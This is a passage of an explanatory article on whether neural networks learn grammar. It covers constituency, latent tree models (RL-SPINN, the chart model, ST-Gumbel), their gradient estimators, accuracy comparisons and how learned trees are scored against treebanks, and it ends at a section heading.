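# Testing whether neural networks learn grammar: latent tree models and acceptability judgements

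## What it means for a network to learn grammar

Grammar is the system of rules by which the words of a language combine into sentences. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, example by example, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Neural networks now translate, answer questions and write prose in many languages, though most were never given any rules of grammar. Whether they have learned a grammar anyway matters to linguists as well as engineers, because linguists have long disputed how much a learner must know in advance to learn a language from examples.

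In *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, a survey for linguists, Linzen and Baroni (2020) explain why neural networks are an interesting test case. Older language-processing systems used symbols that a linguist would recognise, such as parse trees and logical formulas. A network turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and does arithmetic on the vectors. Nothing in a standard design favours the tree-shaped rules that many linguists consider necessary for acquiring a language, so any grammar in the network has to come from its training text. Linzen and Baroni also warn against inferring grammatical skill from practical success, because applications depend mostly on common constructions, while rare ones are often the most informative for theory.

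Samuel Bowman, of New York University, presented two tests that were more direct in a seminar in Gothenburg on 12 March 2018, *Two Early Efforts toward Using Deep Learning in Syntax and Semantics* (Bowman, 2018). He described both ongoing projects as attempts to answer a single question. Given that the networks start with no substantial knowledge about language, he asked, "what can their (partial) successes tell us about language?" With Adina Williams, Andrew Drozdov and Nikita Nangia, he studied latent tree learning, in which a network learns its own way of grouping the words in each sentence while it learns some other task, and the researchers then inspect the groupings. With Alex Warstadt, he collected sentences that linguists had judged acceptable or unacceptable in published work, and trained networks to make the same judgements. For example, "The earth revolves around the sun" is acceptable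 English and "The earth revolves the sun" is not. The collection, some 7,000 judgements at the time, was a draft of what became the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA).

### Constituents and parse trees

Both tests rest on the idea that a sentence has parts larger than words. In *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, a textbook chapter, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a constituent as a group of words that behaves as a single unit. Part of the evidence that a group is a constituent is where it can appear. For example, "three parties from Brooklyn" can come before "arrive", just as "they" can, but "from" on its own cannot. In *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) apply further tests for constituents to the phrase "shot his gun". "Did so" can replace it, it can answer the question "what did he do?",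 and a speaker can leave it out the second time, as in "He shot his gun, but Bill didn't". The words "he shot" fail these tests.

"The cat sat down" divides in the same way into "the cat" and "sat down". A parse tree records such divisions and can be written compactly with brackets: ((the cat) (sat down)). Each inner pair of brackets encloses a constituent, and the outermost pair encloses the whole sentence. Textbook trees usually have labels, such as NP for a noun phrase, and their nodes may have three or more branches. The trees in latent tree learning have no labels and exactly two branches at every join. Many wrong trees are still possible, since four words allow five binary trees and ten words allow 4,862. The five for "the cat sat down" include a left-branching tree, (((the cat) sat) down), which starts at the left edge and adds one word at a time, and its mirror image, the right-branching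 tree (the (cat (sat down))).

The choice of tree can change what a sentence means. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with "I saw the man with the telescope", which has two readings and a tree for each:

- (I (saw (the (man (with (the telescope)))))): the man had the telescope.
- (I ((saw (the man)) (with (the telescope)))): the speaker used the telescope to see him.

In "I saw the man with the telescope", "man with the telescope" is a constituent if the man has the telescope. If the speaker has it, "saw the man" is a constituent and "with the telescope" modifies it. Jurafsky and Martin call this structural ambiguity, since the same words in the same order can have either structure.

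### Rules about order and rules about structure

A standard argument that grammatical rules refer to constituents comes from subject-verb agreement. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A linear rule, which refers only to word order, might make the verb agree with the most recent noun, "cabinet", and wrongly yield "is". A hierarchical rule uses the tree to find the subject constituent, "the keys to the cabinet", and makes the verb agree with its main noun, or head, "keys", which yields "are". Adding more words after the head does not change this result. Psycholinguists call a noun like "cabinet", which comes between the head and the verb and differs from the head in number, an attractor.

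In most sentences the two rules give the same verb form, because the most recent noun is usually the head. Linzen and colleagues tested this on over a million agreement problems from Wikipedia. One network saw all the words before the verb and had to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. A baseline network saw only the common nouns, without the small words that mark structure. The baseline was wrong in only 4.2% of cases, against 0.83% for the full network. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the baseline's error rate rose to 46.4% and the full network's to about 6%. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a network uses hierarchy, and the rare sentences with attractors provide most of the evidence.

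A test sentence that rules out one linear rule may not rule out another. "Agree with the first noun" gives the right answer for the sentence about the keys and the cabinet, and Linzen and Baroni cite evidence that some networks pay undue attention to the first noun. "Near the doors, the key to the cabinets is missing" rules out agreement with either the first noun or the last noun before the verb, because both are plural and the head of the subject is singular.

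### Networks that work in order and networks that follow a tree

A sequential network reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word, it combines the previous hidden state with the new word's vector to compute a new hidden state, a vector that summarises the sentence so far. Anything the network retains about the beginning of the sentence has to be carried forward in this vector. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the most common sequential network of the late 2010s, adds a second vector, the memory cell, and a set of gates. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1, recomputed at each word, that control how much old memory the network keeps, how much new material it writes and how much of the result it passes on.

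*Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Tai, Socher and Manning, 2015) extended this design to trees. The binary version of its TreeLSTM merges the vectors of two neighbouring parts of a sentence into one, in the order given by a tree. Each part has its own forget gate, so the network can learn to keep most of a verb phrase and discard most of the noun phrase next to it. Given ((the cat) (sat down)), it merges "the" with "cat", then "sat" with "down", and then the two results. The last vector represents the sentence. The tree usually comes from a parsing program, but in latent tree learning the network produces it.

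Given the left-branching tree (((the cat) sat) down), the same network merges "the" with "cat", adds "sat" to the result and then adds "down". An LSTM works in the same order, updating a running summary with one new word at each step. Tai and colleagues point out that the ordinary LSTM is the special case of a TreeLSTM in which the tree is a chain, where each node has one child and takes a word as a separate input. In the binary TreeLSTM, the new word enters as a second child instead, so the order of operations is the same but the equations differ slightly. Williams and colleagues accordingly call a network with left-branching trees "roughly equivalent" to a sequential one.

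Because of this equivalence, a network that settles on left-branching trees for every sentence is in effect an LSTM. Its trees also describe English poorly, since English tends to branch to the right. For the sentence about the keys, a left-branching tree treats "the keys to" and "the keys to the" as constituents. The network's vectors might still contain some grammar. Yogatama, Blunsom and colleagues (2016) observe in *Learning to Compose Words into Sentences with Reinforcement Learning* that a sequential network, which has no explicit hierarchy, must learn to simulate one internally. Inspecting the left-branching tree would not reveal such a simulation.

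Transformers, which have since replaced LSTMs in most language processing, avoid the word-by-word bottleneck. They use attention, which lets the vector for each word draw directly on the vectors of other words, in proportions that the network computes from the words themselves. They have no built-in parse tree either.

The term "language model" describes what a network does, so LSTMs and transformers, though built differently, can both be language models. The textbook chapter *Introduction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by giving each possible next word a probability. After "the keys to the cabinet", a good language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its words (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *RNNs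 and LSTMs*). Training a language model requires only text, whereas training a classifier, which sorts sentences into categories such as acceptable and unacceptable, requires examples that people have labelled.

### A task and a set of reference trees

Latent tree learning also needs a training task that might reward good trees. In the experiments of the late 2010s, this was most often natural language inference (NLI). As Bowman, Gauthier and colleagues (2016) describe it in *A Fast Unified Model for Parsing and Sentence Understanding*, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, a premise describing a girl in a red coat making a snow angel entails the hypothesis "A girl outside plays in the snow". They used the Stanford NLI corpus, which has about 570,000 such pairs labelled by human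 annotators. A latent tree model learns from the sentences and labels alone. Researchers hope that sensible groupings of words will produce better representations of meaning, and therefore more correct labels, so that training for the labels will also improve the trees.

To find out whether a network has learned grammar, researchers compare its trees with those in a treebank, a corpus in which every sentence has a parse tree. In the usual method of making a treebank, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, a parsing program proposes a tree for each sentence and linguists correct it by hand. Researchers usually test networks on the *Wall Street Journal* articles in the Penn Treebank, the standard treebank for English. Its trees follow one analysis of English, and linguists still argue over the details, so a network whose trees differ from them is not necessarily wrong. It is stronger evidence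 of a mistake if the network's constituents fail the ordinary constituency tests.

### Strings and structures

A grammar in the linguist's sense separates the strings of words that belong to a language from those that do not, and gives each sentence a structure. Noam Chomsky called these weak generation, of strings, and strong generation, of structures. Two grammars can generate the same strings but give them different structures. For example, Jurafsky and Martin replace a rule that builds a phrase from three parts with two rules, one that joins the last two parts and one that attaches the first part to the result. The new grammar generates the same strings, but where the old rule split "leave Boston in the morning" into "leave", "Boston" and "in the morning", the new rules make "Boston in the morning" a constituent.

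An acceptability test is evidence about weak generation. A network's correct judgement of "I saw the man with the telescope" does not show which of the two trees it has assigned, or whether it has assigned one at all. Ott (2017), in *Strong Generative Capacity and the Empirical Base of Linguistic Theory*, thinks that this limits the judgements even as evidence about people. He traces Chomsky's move from an early theory meant to pick out the grammatical sequences of a language to a later one about how structures link sound with meaning, and concludes that the acceptability of strings is not the right kind of data for the later theory. Most linguists still use it, as Ott himself complains. His conclusion seems too strong, at least for networks. The error in "the keys to the cabinet is" depends on the structure of the subject, so a network that judges many such strings correctly has passed an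 indirect test of structure, provided that no linear shortcut would give the same judgements.

Inspecting the trees bears on strong generation, but a network could produce flawless trees and still have no way to reject an ungrammatical sentence. The latent tree networks in Bowman's talk merge neighbouring vectors until one remains, whatever words they receive, so they give a tree to "down the sat cat" as readily as to "the cat sat down". Yogatama and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote, where they describe their model as a grammar for interpreting sentences, not for generating a language.

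## Training a network to build its own parse trees

A latent tree network must choose which neighbouring parts of a sentence to merge, and the usual way of training neural networks does not work for this choice. After each example, a loss function expresses the network's error as a single number. Backpropagation then works backwards through the calculations that produced this number to find the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training adjusts the weights in small steps based on this gradient, so it only works if small changes in the weights have small, measurable effects.

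Suppose a network scores the possible first merges in "the cat sat down", giving 0.5 to "the cat", 0.1 to "cat sat" and 0.4 to "sat down", and merges the pair with the highest score. Raising the score of "sat down" from 0.40 to 0.41 doesn't change the loss, because the network still merges "the cat" and produces the same sentence vector. The gradient through the scores is therefore zero, so it gives no information about how to adjust the weights that produce them. Where the top two scores tie, a tiny change can switch the merge and make the loss jump, so the gradient is undefined. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to train such models, describes this as the basic obstacle to learning any hidden structure made of discrete choices.

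For short sentences, the network could solve this exactly by building a sentence vector for every possible tree, weighting each tree's loss by the tree's probability, and minimising the average, which changes smoothly with the scores. But a 25-word sentence has about 1.3 trillion binary trees, so the three best-known latent tree models, published between 2016 and 2018, use approximations. One draws a single tree at random and learns from how well that tree worked, one blends all the trees, and one picks a single tree but computes the gradient as if it had blended several.

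### The merging function

All three models merge parts with the binary TreeLSTM. Each part of the sentence has a hidden state *h* and a memory cell *c*, both vectors of the same length. To merge a left part (L) and a right part (R), the network computes

$$i = \sigma(W_i[h_L; h_R] + b_i), \qquad o = \sigma(W_o[h_L; h_R] + b_o)$$

$$f_L = \sigma(W_{f_L}[h_L; h_R] + b_{f_L}), \qquad f_R = \sigma(W_{f_R}[h_L; h_R] + b_{f_R})$$

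$$g = \tanh(W_g[h_L; h_R] + b_g)$$

$$c = f_L \odot c_L + f_R \odot c_R + i \odot g, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

Here [h_L; h_R] is the two hidden states concatenated, the *W*s and *b*s are weights, σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector *g* is the new content. The gate *i* controls how much of it the network writes to memory, the forget gates *f* control how much of each part's old memory it keeps, and the gate *o* controls how much of the result it passes on. Each forget gate depends on both parts, so the left part can affect how much the network keeps of the right part's memory, as Tai and colleagues point out.

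The network uses the same weights for every merge. Vectors in these experiments usually have 100 numbers ("100D"), which gives the merging function about 100,000 weights. For natural language inference, the network builds one vector for the premise and one for the hypothesis, and a small classifier computes the label from the two vectors, their product and their difference. Given a tree, all of these steps are differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation can train them. Only the parser, which chooses the tree, needs special methods.

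### RL-SPINN: drawing a tree and rewarding it

Yogatama and colleagues started from SPINN, the Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network of Bowman and colleagues, which builds a tree in a single pass from left to right. The words wait in a queue called the buffer, and a stack holds the parts built so far. SHIFT moves the next word from the buffer to the top of the stack. REDUCE takes the top two items off the stack, merges them with the TreeLSTM and puts the result back. A sentence of N words needs N SHIFTs and N − 1 REDUCEs, 2N − 1 moves in all, and each valid sequence of moves corresponds to exactly one binary tree. For "the cat sat down" there are seven moves:

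- ((the cat) (sat down)): SHIFT, SHIFT, REDUCE, SHIFT, SHIFT, REDUCE, REDUCE
- (((the cat) sat) down): SHIFT, SHIFT, REDUCE, SHIFT, REDUCE, SHIFT, REDUCE
- (the (cat (sat down))): SHIFT, SHIFT, SHIFT, SHIFT, REDUCE, REDUCE, REDUCE

To keep the sequence valid, the model cannot REDUCE when the stack holds fewer than two items or SHIFT when the buffer is empty. In the first sequence above, these rules leave the model a choice only at the third and fifth moves.

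In the original SPINN, a classifier learned to copy the moves of a conventional parser. Yogatama and colleagues trained the model without a parser to copy. Their two-layer policy network takes the hidden states of the top two stack items and the vector of the next word, and assigns probabilities to SHIFT and REDUCE. During training, the model samples each move from these probabilities. When the tree is complete, a separate classifier predicts a label from the sentence vectors, and the reward is the probability it gives to the correct label. The formula they maximise uses the logarithm of this probability. Williams and colleagues later named the model RL-SPINN, for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

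The policy network still needs a gradient, and Yogatama and colleagues took it from REINFORCE, an algorithm of 1992. Let p(t) be the probability that the policy network produces tree t, and R(t) the reward for that tree. The aim is to raise the expected reward, the sum of p(t)R(t) over all trees. The rate of change of log p(t) is the rate of change of p(t) divided by p(t), so

$$\nabla \sum_t p(t)R(t) = \sum_t R(t)\,\nabla p(t) = \sum_t p(t)\,R(t)\,\nabla \log p(t)$$

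The last expression is an average over trees drawn from the policy network, so the program can estimate it from a single tree. It draws a tree, observes the reward, and multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the moves that built the tree. The reward need not be smooth. Training makes a sequence of moves that led to a high reward more likely.

The REINFORCE estimate is unbiased, which means that it averages out to the true gradient over many draws, but it has high variance, so single estimates scatter widely. Suppose that a parser chooses between two trees, each with probability 0.5, and that they earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.7. Let p = σ(s) be the probability of drawing the better tree, where s is the score that favours it. The expected reward then rises with s at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.025. If the parser draws the better tree, REINFORCE estimates this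 rate as 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it draws the worse tree, the estimate is 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35. The two estimates average to 0.025, but each is at least fourteen times too large in magnitude, and the second has the wrong sign.

The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, a guess at the usual reward, from the reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.75, the better tree gives 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 and the worse tree gives −0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.025, so both estimates are exactly right. Subtracting a constant introduces no bias, because the probabilities of all trees sum to one and so their changes cancel. In their reimplementation of RL-SPINN, Williams and colleagues used an exponential moving average, a running mean of past rewards in which recent ones count for more. They also tried two other baselines, a separate network that predicts the reward and the reward for the tree the parser currently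 scores highest, but neither did better. Niculae and colleagues advise against ever using REINFORCE without such a correction.

Real sentences are harder than the example, even with a baseline. A ten-word sentence has thousands of possible trees, and the reward depends on the difficulty of the sentence pair and the current state of the classifier as well as on the tree. The network also receives only one reward, after all 19 moves, so a single bad merge early in an otherwise sensible tree gets the same credit as the good merges around it.

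### The chart model: computing every constituent

In *Jointly Learning Sentence Embeddings and Syntax with Unsupervised Tree-LSTMs*, Maillard, Clark and Yogatama (2017) avoided random draws. They adapted the chart, a table from classical parsing with one cell for every span (unbroken run of words) in the sentence. The chart for "the cat sat down" has ten cells, one each for the four single words, three pairs, two triples and the whole sentence. The network fills in the cells from the shortest spans to the longest.

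A cell for two words has only one possible merge. The cell for "the cat sat" has two, since the network can merge "the" with "cat sat" or "the cat" with "sat". It computes both with the TreeLSTM and compares each resulting hidden state with a trained vector *u*. The measure is the cosine, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. A softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, then gives the weights for a blend:

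$$e_k = \cos(u, h_k), \qquad s_k = \frac{\exp(e_k/t)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/t)}, \qquad h = \sum_k s_k h_k, \qquad c = \sum_k s_k c_k$$

The cell stores the blended vectors, which are then used to compute the vectors for longer spans. The top cell contains the sentence vector. Every step is differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation trains the scores along with the rest of the network.

The lower the temperature *t*, the closer the blend is to a single choice. If the two ways of building "the cat sat" have cosines of 0.6 and 0.4, their weights are 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 at 0.1. At 0.01 the first has almost all the weight. Maillard and colleagues started at 1 and lowered the temperature steadily during training, so that the network would begin by exploring all trees and end close to using only one.

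The gradient has no sampling variance, because it involves no random draws, and it is the exact gradient of the network that produced the output. But that network does not use a single tree. When two options in any cell both keep substantial weight, the sentence vector is a mixture of several parses, which weakens the claim that the model has learned a single structure for the sentence. Maillard and Clark (2018), in *Latent Tree Learning with Differentiable Parsers*, found that this sometimes happened even late in training, and noted that it might give the model an unfair advantage over models restricted to one tree.

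The chart is also large. Building one tree over 25 words takes 24 merges, while filling the chart takes 2,600, and that number grows with the cube of the sentence length. Backpropagation requires keeping the intermediate results of every merge in memory.

### ST-Gumbel: a hard choice forwards and a soft one backwards

Choi, Yoo and Lee (2018), in *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures*, wanted a single tree for each sentence without the noise of REINFORCE. Their model, which later papers call ST-Gumbel, builds the tree from the bottom up. At each step it merges every adjacent pair with the TreeLSTM to get candidate vectors. It scores each candidate by its dot product with a trained query vector and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. It then keeps one candidate, discards the others and copies the parts it didn't merge to the next step. A sentence of N words is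 reduced to one vector after N − 1 steps. Unlike a parser that reads from left to right, this one can begin anywhere in the sentence, with whichever merge scores highest.

During training, the model uses the Gumbel-max trick to draw the pair at random according to the probabilities, so that it tries out different trees. For each candidate, the program draws a number *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes g = −log(−log u), called Gumbel noise. It adds this noise to the logarithm of the candidate's probability and picks the candidate with the largest sum. This selects each candidate with exactly its assigned probability. The trick helps with training because all the randomness is in *u*, which does not depend on the weights. Only taking the largest sum still blocks the gradient, and a softmax can stand in for that step.

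The table below shows the first step for "the cat sat down", using the probabilities from the beginning of the section, three draws of *u* and a temperature of 1.

| Pair | Probability | Log-probability | Draw *u* | Noise *g* | Sum | Soft weight | Hard choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.3 | −0.19 | −0.88 | 0.25 | 0 |
| cat sat | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.5 | 0.37 | −1.94 | 0.09 | 0 |
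| sat down | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.7 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 1 |

"The cat" was more likely, but "sat down" is chosen because its random draw happened to be higher. Over many draws, "the cat" would be chosen 50% of the time and "sat down" 40%. The soft weights are the softmax of the sums, so they differ from the probabilities because they include the noise from this draw.

In the forward pass, which calculates the label from the words, the network uses the hard choice, so the vectors for the rejected merges don't affect the result. The next step starts from three parts, "the", "cat" and "sat down", and the candidates are "the cat" and "cat sat down". In the backward pass, which calculates the gradient, the program treats the hard values 0, 0 and 1 as if they were the soft weights 0.25, 0.09 and 0.67. Unlike the hard values, soft weights respond to small changes in the scores. Raising the score of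 "sat down" by 0.01 would raise its soft weight by about 0.0022 and lower those of "the cat" and "cat sat" by about 0.0016 and 0.0006. The error signal can therefore reach the scores of all three pairs, including the two that lost, whereas REINFORCE uses information only about the tree it drew.

A straight-through (ST) estimator replaces a function that blocks gradients with a smooth one, but only in the backward pass. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) combined this estimator with Gumbel noise and compared it with older methods on the task of predicting the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, through layers of random discrete choices. The loss was 59.7 with the ST Gumbel estimator and 73.1 with REINFORCE (lower is better). Using the smooth function in both passes gave a slightly lower loss of 59.0.

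The estimator is biased because the gradient is computed for a network that blends merges, while the network that produced the label chose one. Averaging over more draws does not remove this bias. Choi and colleagues concede that the estimator is "obviously" biased but defend it because it works. Lowering the temperature brings the soft weights closer to the hard choice, but it makes the gradients erratic. At a temperature of 0.1, the draw in the table would give "sat down" a soft weight above 0.999, which hardly responds to the scores, whereas the weights in a near tie would respond more strongly than any draw's weights can at temperature 1. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) notes that the variance of the fully soft version grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Choi and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 throughout and found that lowering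 it during training did not help. Williams and colleagues got their best results by letting the network learn the temperature.

After training, the model no longer adds noise and always merges the most likely pair. In the example, it would merge "the cat" first, regardless of which pairs it tried in training.

A score based on two neighbouring words uses very little context for a parsing decision, so in their stronger version Choi and colleagues first run an ordinary LSTM over the sentence from left to right, then build the tree over its hidden states instead of the bare word vectors. This "leaf LSTM" raised accuracy by about one percentage point. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because each word's vector contains information about everything to its left before the first merge, so a poor tree may do little damage. SPINN has a similar component, a tracking LSTM that follows the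 parse and passes a running summary to each merge.

### Combining the methods

How a model builds trees and how it gets a gradient are separate choices, and later researchers combined them in new ways. *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics* (2019) trained the bottom-up parser of Choi and colleagues with REINFORCE, using several techniques to reduce its variance. Maillard and Clark instead used backpropagation to train a parser that makes SHIFT and REDUCE moves.

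Maillard and Clark's parser uses beam search, which keeps several of the highest-scoring sequences of moves at each point instead of drawing just one. It keeps 50 at the start of training and 5 after two passes through the data. Each surviving sequence gives a sentence vector. The forward pass uses only the best sequence's vector, but the backward pass computes gradients as if the output were a weighted sum of all the vectors, as a straight-through estimator does. With 100D vectors, this model labelled 83.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly. Maillard and Clark also retrained the chart model with a straight-through estimator in each cell, so that it used a single tree. It scored 82.2%, against 81.6% for the 2017 version, so the chart model's accuracy had not depended on blending several trees.

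### What the methods cost

The table compares the three original models with 100D vectors. The number of merges is for one sentence of 25 words.

| Model | Gradient for the parser | Merges | SNLI training time | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-SPINN (Yogatama and colleagues) | Unbiased, high variance | 24 | 72–96 hours | 80.5% |
| Chart model (Maillard and colleagues) | Exact, but for a blend of trees | 2,600 | 240 hours | 81.6% |
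| ST-Gumbel (Choi and colleagues) | Biased, lower variance | 300 | 0.6 hours | 82.6% |

The training times come from Choi and colleagues, who measured their own model and copied the other two figures from the original papers. These times exaggerate the difference between the methods because the hardware and batch sizes differed. Maillard and colleagues trained the chart model on an ordinary processor, which took a week and a half, while Choi and colleagues used a graphics processor, which does many calculations at once. Choi and colleagues processed examples in batches of 128, and Maillard and colleagues in batches of 16. Yogatama and colleagues processed one example at a time, because every sentence had a different tree and their program had to set up the calculation again for each.

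That limit was partly a matter of programming. Bowman and colleagues had already shown how to run SPINN in batches, by storing only the top of the stack at each step along with pointers to the earlier entries. With 512 sentences at a time, their version computed sentence vectors about 25 times as fast as a conventional tree network on a CPU. But programming doesn't explain the whole difference in training speed. Choi and colleagues report that their model needed fewer passes through the data than the chart model, and that it still converged faster when they cut its batches to 16 or 32. Yogatama and colleagues found that learning the trees took two or three times as long as training the same network with fixed ones.

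Yogatama and colleagues explain that they kept to 100D vectors because training took so long, while Choi and colleagues could train networks with 300D and 600D vectors in under four hours each.

### The accuracies that made the trees look useful

These models drew interest because they outperformed networks that had the same merging function but got their trees from a conventional parser. Yogatama and colleagues reported 80.5% accuracy on SNLI with learned trees and 78.5% with the parser's trees. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, learned trees scored 86.5%, the parser's trees 85.3% and a left-to-right network 84.7%. Learned trees also did better than the parser's at rating how closely two sentences are related and at predicting the words of the next sentence in a review. The best model on those two tasks was a hybrid that was rewarded early in training for agreeing with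 the parser and then left to find its own trees.

Maillard and colleagues added a task in which the network reads a definition and has to find the word it defines. For definitions it had not seen in training, the median rank of the right word among more than 66,000 was 40 with learned trees and 79 with the parser's trees. They caution that the parser was working from damaged text, because the data had lost all its punctuation.

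Choi and colleagues' 300D model reached 85.6% on SNLI, compared with 83.2% for the 300D SPINN, which had learned to parse from a conventional parser. Their 600D model scored 86.0% with 10 million weights, while the best sentence-encoding model of the time scored 86.1% with 140 million. They conjectured that trees suited to the task help a network encode sentences better than a linguist's parse trees do. In one sentence they examined, the model trained on inference grouped "i love this" first, while the model trained on film reviews grouped "this very much".

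These comparisons support the conjecture less than they seem to. In the experiments of Yogatama and colleagues, the left-to-right network scored 80.2% on SNLI, only 0.3 points below the learned trees. With about 10,000 test pairs, each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points from chance alone. The parser's trees did worst of all the structures they tried, below even strictly right-branching trees, which scored 79.1%, so outscoring the parser's trees is weak evidence. In the chart model paper, learned trees scored 81.6%, the parser's trees 81.5% and right-branching trees 81.3%. When such different trees do about equally well on a task, training on that task does little to push a network toward good ones.

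Choi and colleagues compared their model with results from earlier papers, whose networks had different classifiers and training settings, so the larger margins they reported may not come from the trees. When Williams and colleagues trained the models in a single code base, ST-Gumbel beat a plain LSTM on SNLI by 0.7 points, and RL-SPINN did not beat it.

Even a solid gain in accuracy would be indirect evidence about the trees. Niculae and colleagues describe an experiment in which the researchers knew the task's hidden structure in advance. Soft blends and straight-through estimators reached similar accuracy on the task, but the soft blends were worse at recovering the structure.

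## Scoring the trees a network has learned

The trees therefore need a score of their own. When Williams and colleagues began their study, no paper on latent tree learning had evaluated its trees in any depth. Their procedure, much of which later researchers adopted, has six steps:

1. Run the trained network on sentences from a treebank and save the tree it builds for each.
2. Compute the unlabelled F1 between these trees and the treebank's.
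3. Compute the same score for trivial trees, which a program makes without looking at the words.
4. Train the model several times and compute the F1 between the trees of different runs, called self-F1.
5. Measure how deep the trees are.
6. Read some of the trees.

### Computing unlabelled F1

RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel build one tree per sentence, so the researcher can save that tree directly. A chart model blends many trees, so the researcher has to extract one, for example by starting at the top cell and following the split with the largest weight. Before scoring, the program strips the labels from the treebank's trees and removes any node with only one branch, because without a label it covers the same words as the node below it.

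Suppose that the treebank has ((the cat) (sat down)) and the network produces (((the cat) sat) down). The constituents longer than one word are:

- treebank: "the cat", "sat down", "the cat sat down"
- network: "the cat", "the cat sat", "the cat sat down"

The two trees share "the cat" and the whole sentence. Precision (P) is the fraction of the network's constituents that are also in the treebank's tree, and recall (R) is the fraction of the treebank's constituents that the network found. Both are 2/3 here. F1 is their harmonic mean:

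$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3}}{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3}} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 67\%$$

Every tree includes the whole sentence as a constituent, so it always matches. If the program leaves it out, each tree has two constituents and the trees share one, which gives an F1 of 50%. If the program counts the whole sentence and the four single words, which also always match, the trees share six of seven constituents and the F1 is 86%. An F1 therefore means little unless the researcher states which constituents the program counted. According to *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision* (2021), the standard scoring program, evalb, counts the whole sentence, but papers on parsing without example trees usually leave it out.

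Precision and recall are equal when both trees are binary, because binary trees over the same words have the same number of constituents. But many treebank nodes have three or more branches. If the treebank has "the old cat" as one flat phrase in ((the old cat) sat), a binary tree must add either "the old" or "old cat". The tree (((the old) cat) sat) then has a recall of 100% but a precision of 2/3, and an F1 of 80%, even though it is consistent with the treebank's tree. Williams and colleagues avoided this penalty by converting the treebank's trees to binary ones first, but then a program determines whether "the old" or "old cat" counts as correct.

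Punctuation has a surprisingly large effect on the scores. In the right-branching tree for "The cat sat down.", every constituent ends with the full stop, so the tree contains "sat down" plus the full stop but not the treebank's verb phrase, "sat down". Without the full stop, the tree gets the verb phrase right. The table gives the F1 of trivial trees on the test portion of the *Wall Street Journal* treebank under two sets of conventions. The first column comes from *Unsupervised Latent Tree Induction with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders* (Drozdov, Verga and colleagues, 2019), which followed the setup of Williams and colleagues, and the second comes from *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (Kim, Dyer and Rush, 2019).

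| Trees | Punctuation kept, binary treebank trees, whole sentence counted | Punctuation removed, original treebank trees, whole sentence not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Left-branching | 13.1 | 8.7 |
| Right-branching | 16.5 | 39.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 19.2 |
| Best possible binary trees | 100 | 84.3 |

A network that scored 30 would be well above right-branching trees in the first column and well below them in the second. Removing punctuation is now the usual choice. *Improved Latent Tree Induction with Distant Supervision via Span Constraints* (2021) defends this choice, arguing that a network need not attach commas and full stops where the treebank's guidelines put them, as long as it treats them consistently.

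Researchers also average F1 in two ways. If a network finds one of the two constituents in a short sentence and four of the twenty in a long one, its sentence-level F1 is the mean of 50% and 20%, or 35%. Its corpus-level F1 pools the constituents, giving 5 out of 22, or 23%. Sentence-level F1 gives more weight to short sentences, which are easier to parse.

### Trivial trees, self-F1 and depth

Random trees can get a fairly high F1 by chance. A three-word sentence has only two possible binary trees, so two picked at random are identical half the time. Otherwise, the only constituent they share is the whole sentence, which gives an F1 of 50%, so the average is 75%. Chance agreement falls as sentences get longer, and scoring random trees measures it for a particular corpus. Comparing the network's trees with balanced trees (which keep splitting the sentence in half), left-branching trees and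 right-branching trees shows whether the network has settled on a fixed shape.

Self-F1 is the average F1 between the trees from each pair of runs of a model, so it requires no treebank. Five runs make ten pairs. A model's self-F1 needs to be compared with that of trivial trees, because balanced trees are the same every time and have a self-F1 of 100.

The depth of a word is the number of merges between it and the finished sentence vector. In a balanced tree over 16 words, every word has a depth of four. In a left-branching tree, the first two words have a depth of 15, the last word has a depth of one, and the average depth is 8.4.

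The researcher should choose a model's settings, such as its learning rate, without looking at the treebank. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, examined several parsers that had supposedly learned without example trees, though their designers had tuned them for F1 on 1,700 treebank sentences. A conventional parser trained on those sentences beat all of these parsers, even with only 50 sentences for training and 5 for tuning. Williams and colleagues tuned their models only for accuracy on the inference task.

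### The replication by Williams, Drozdov and Bowman

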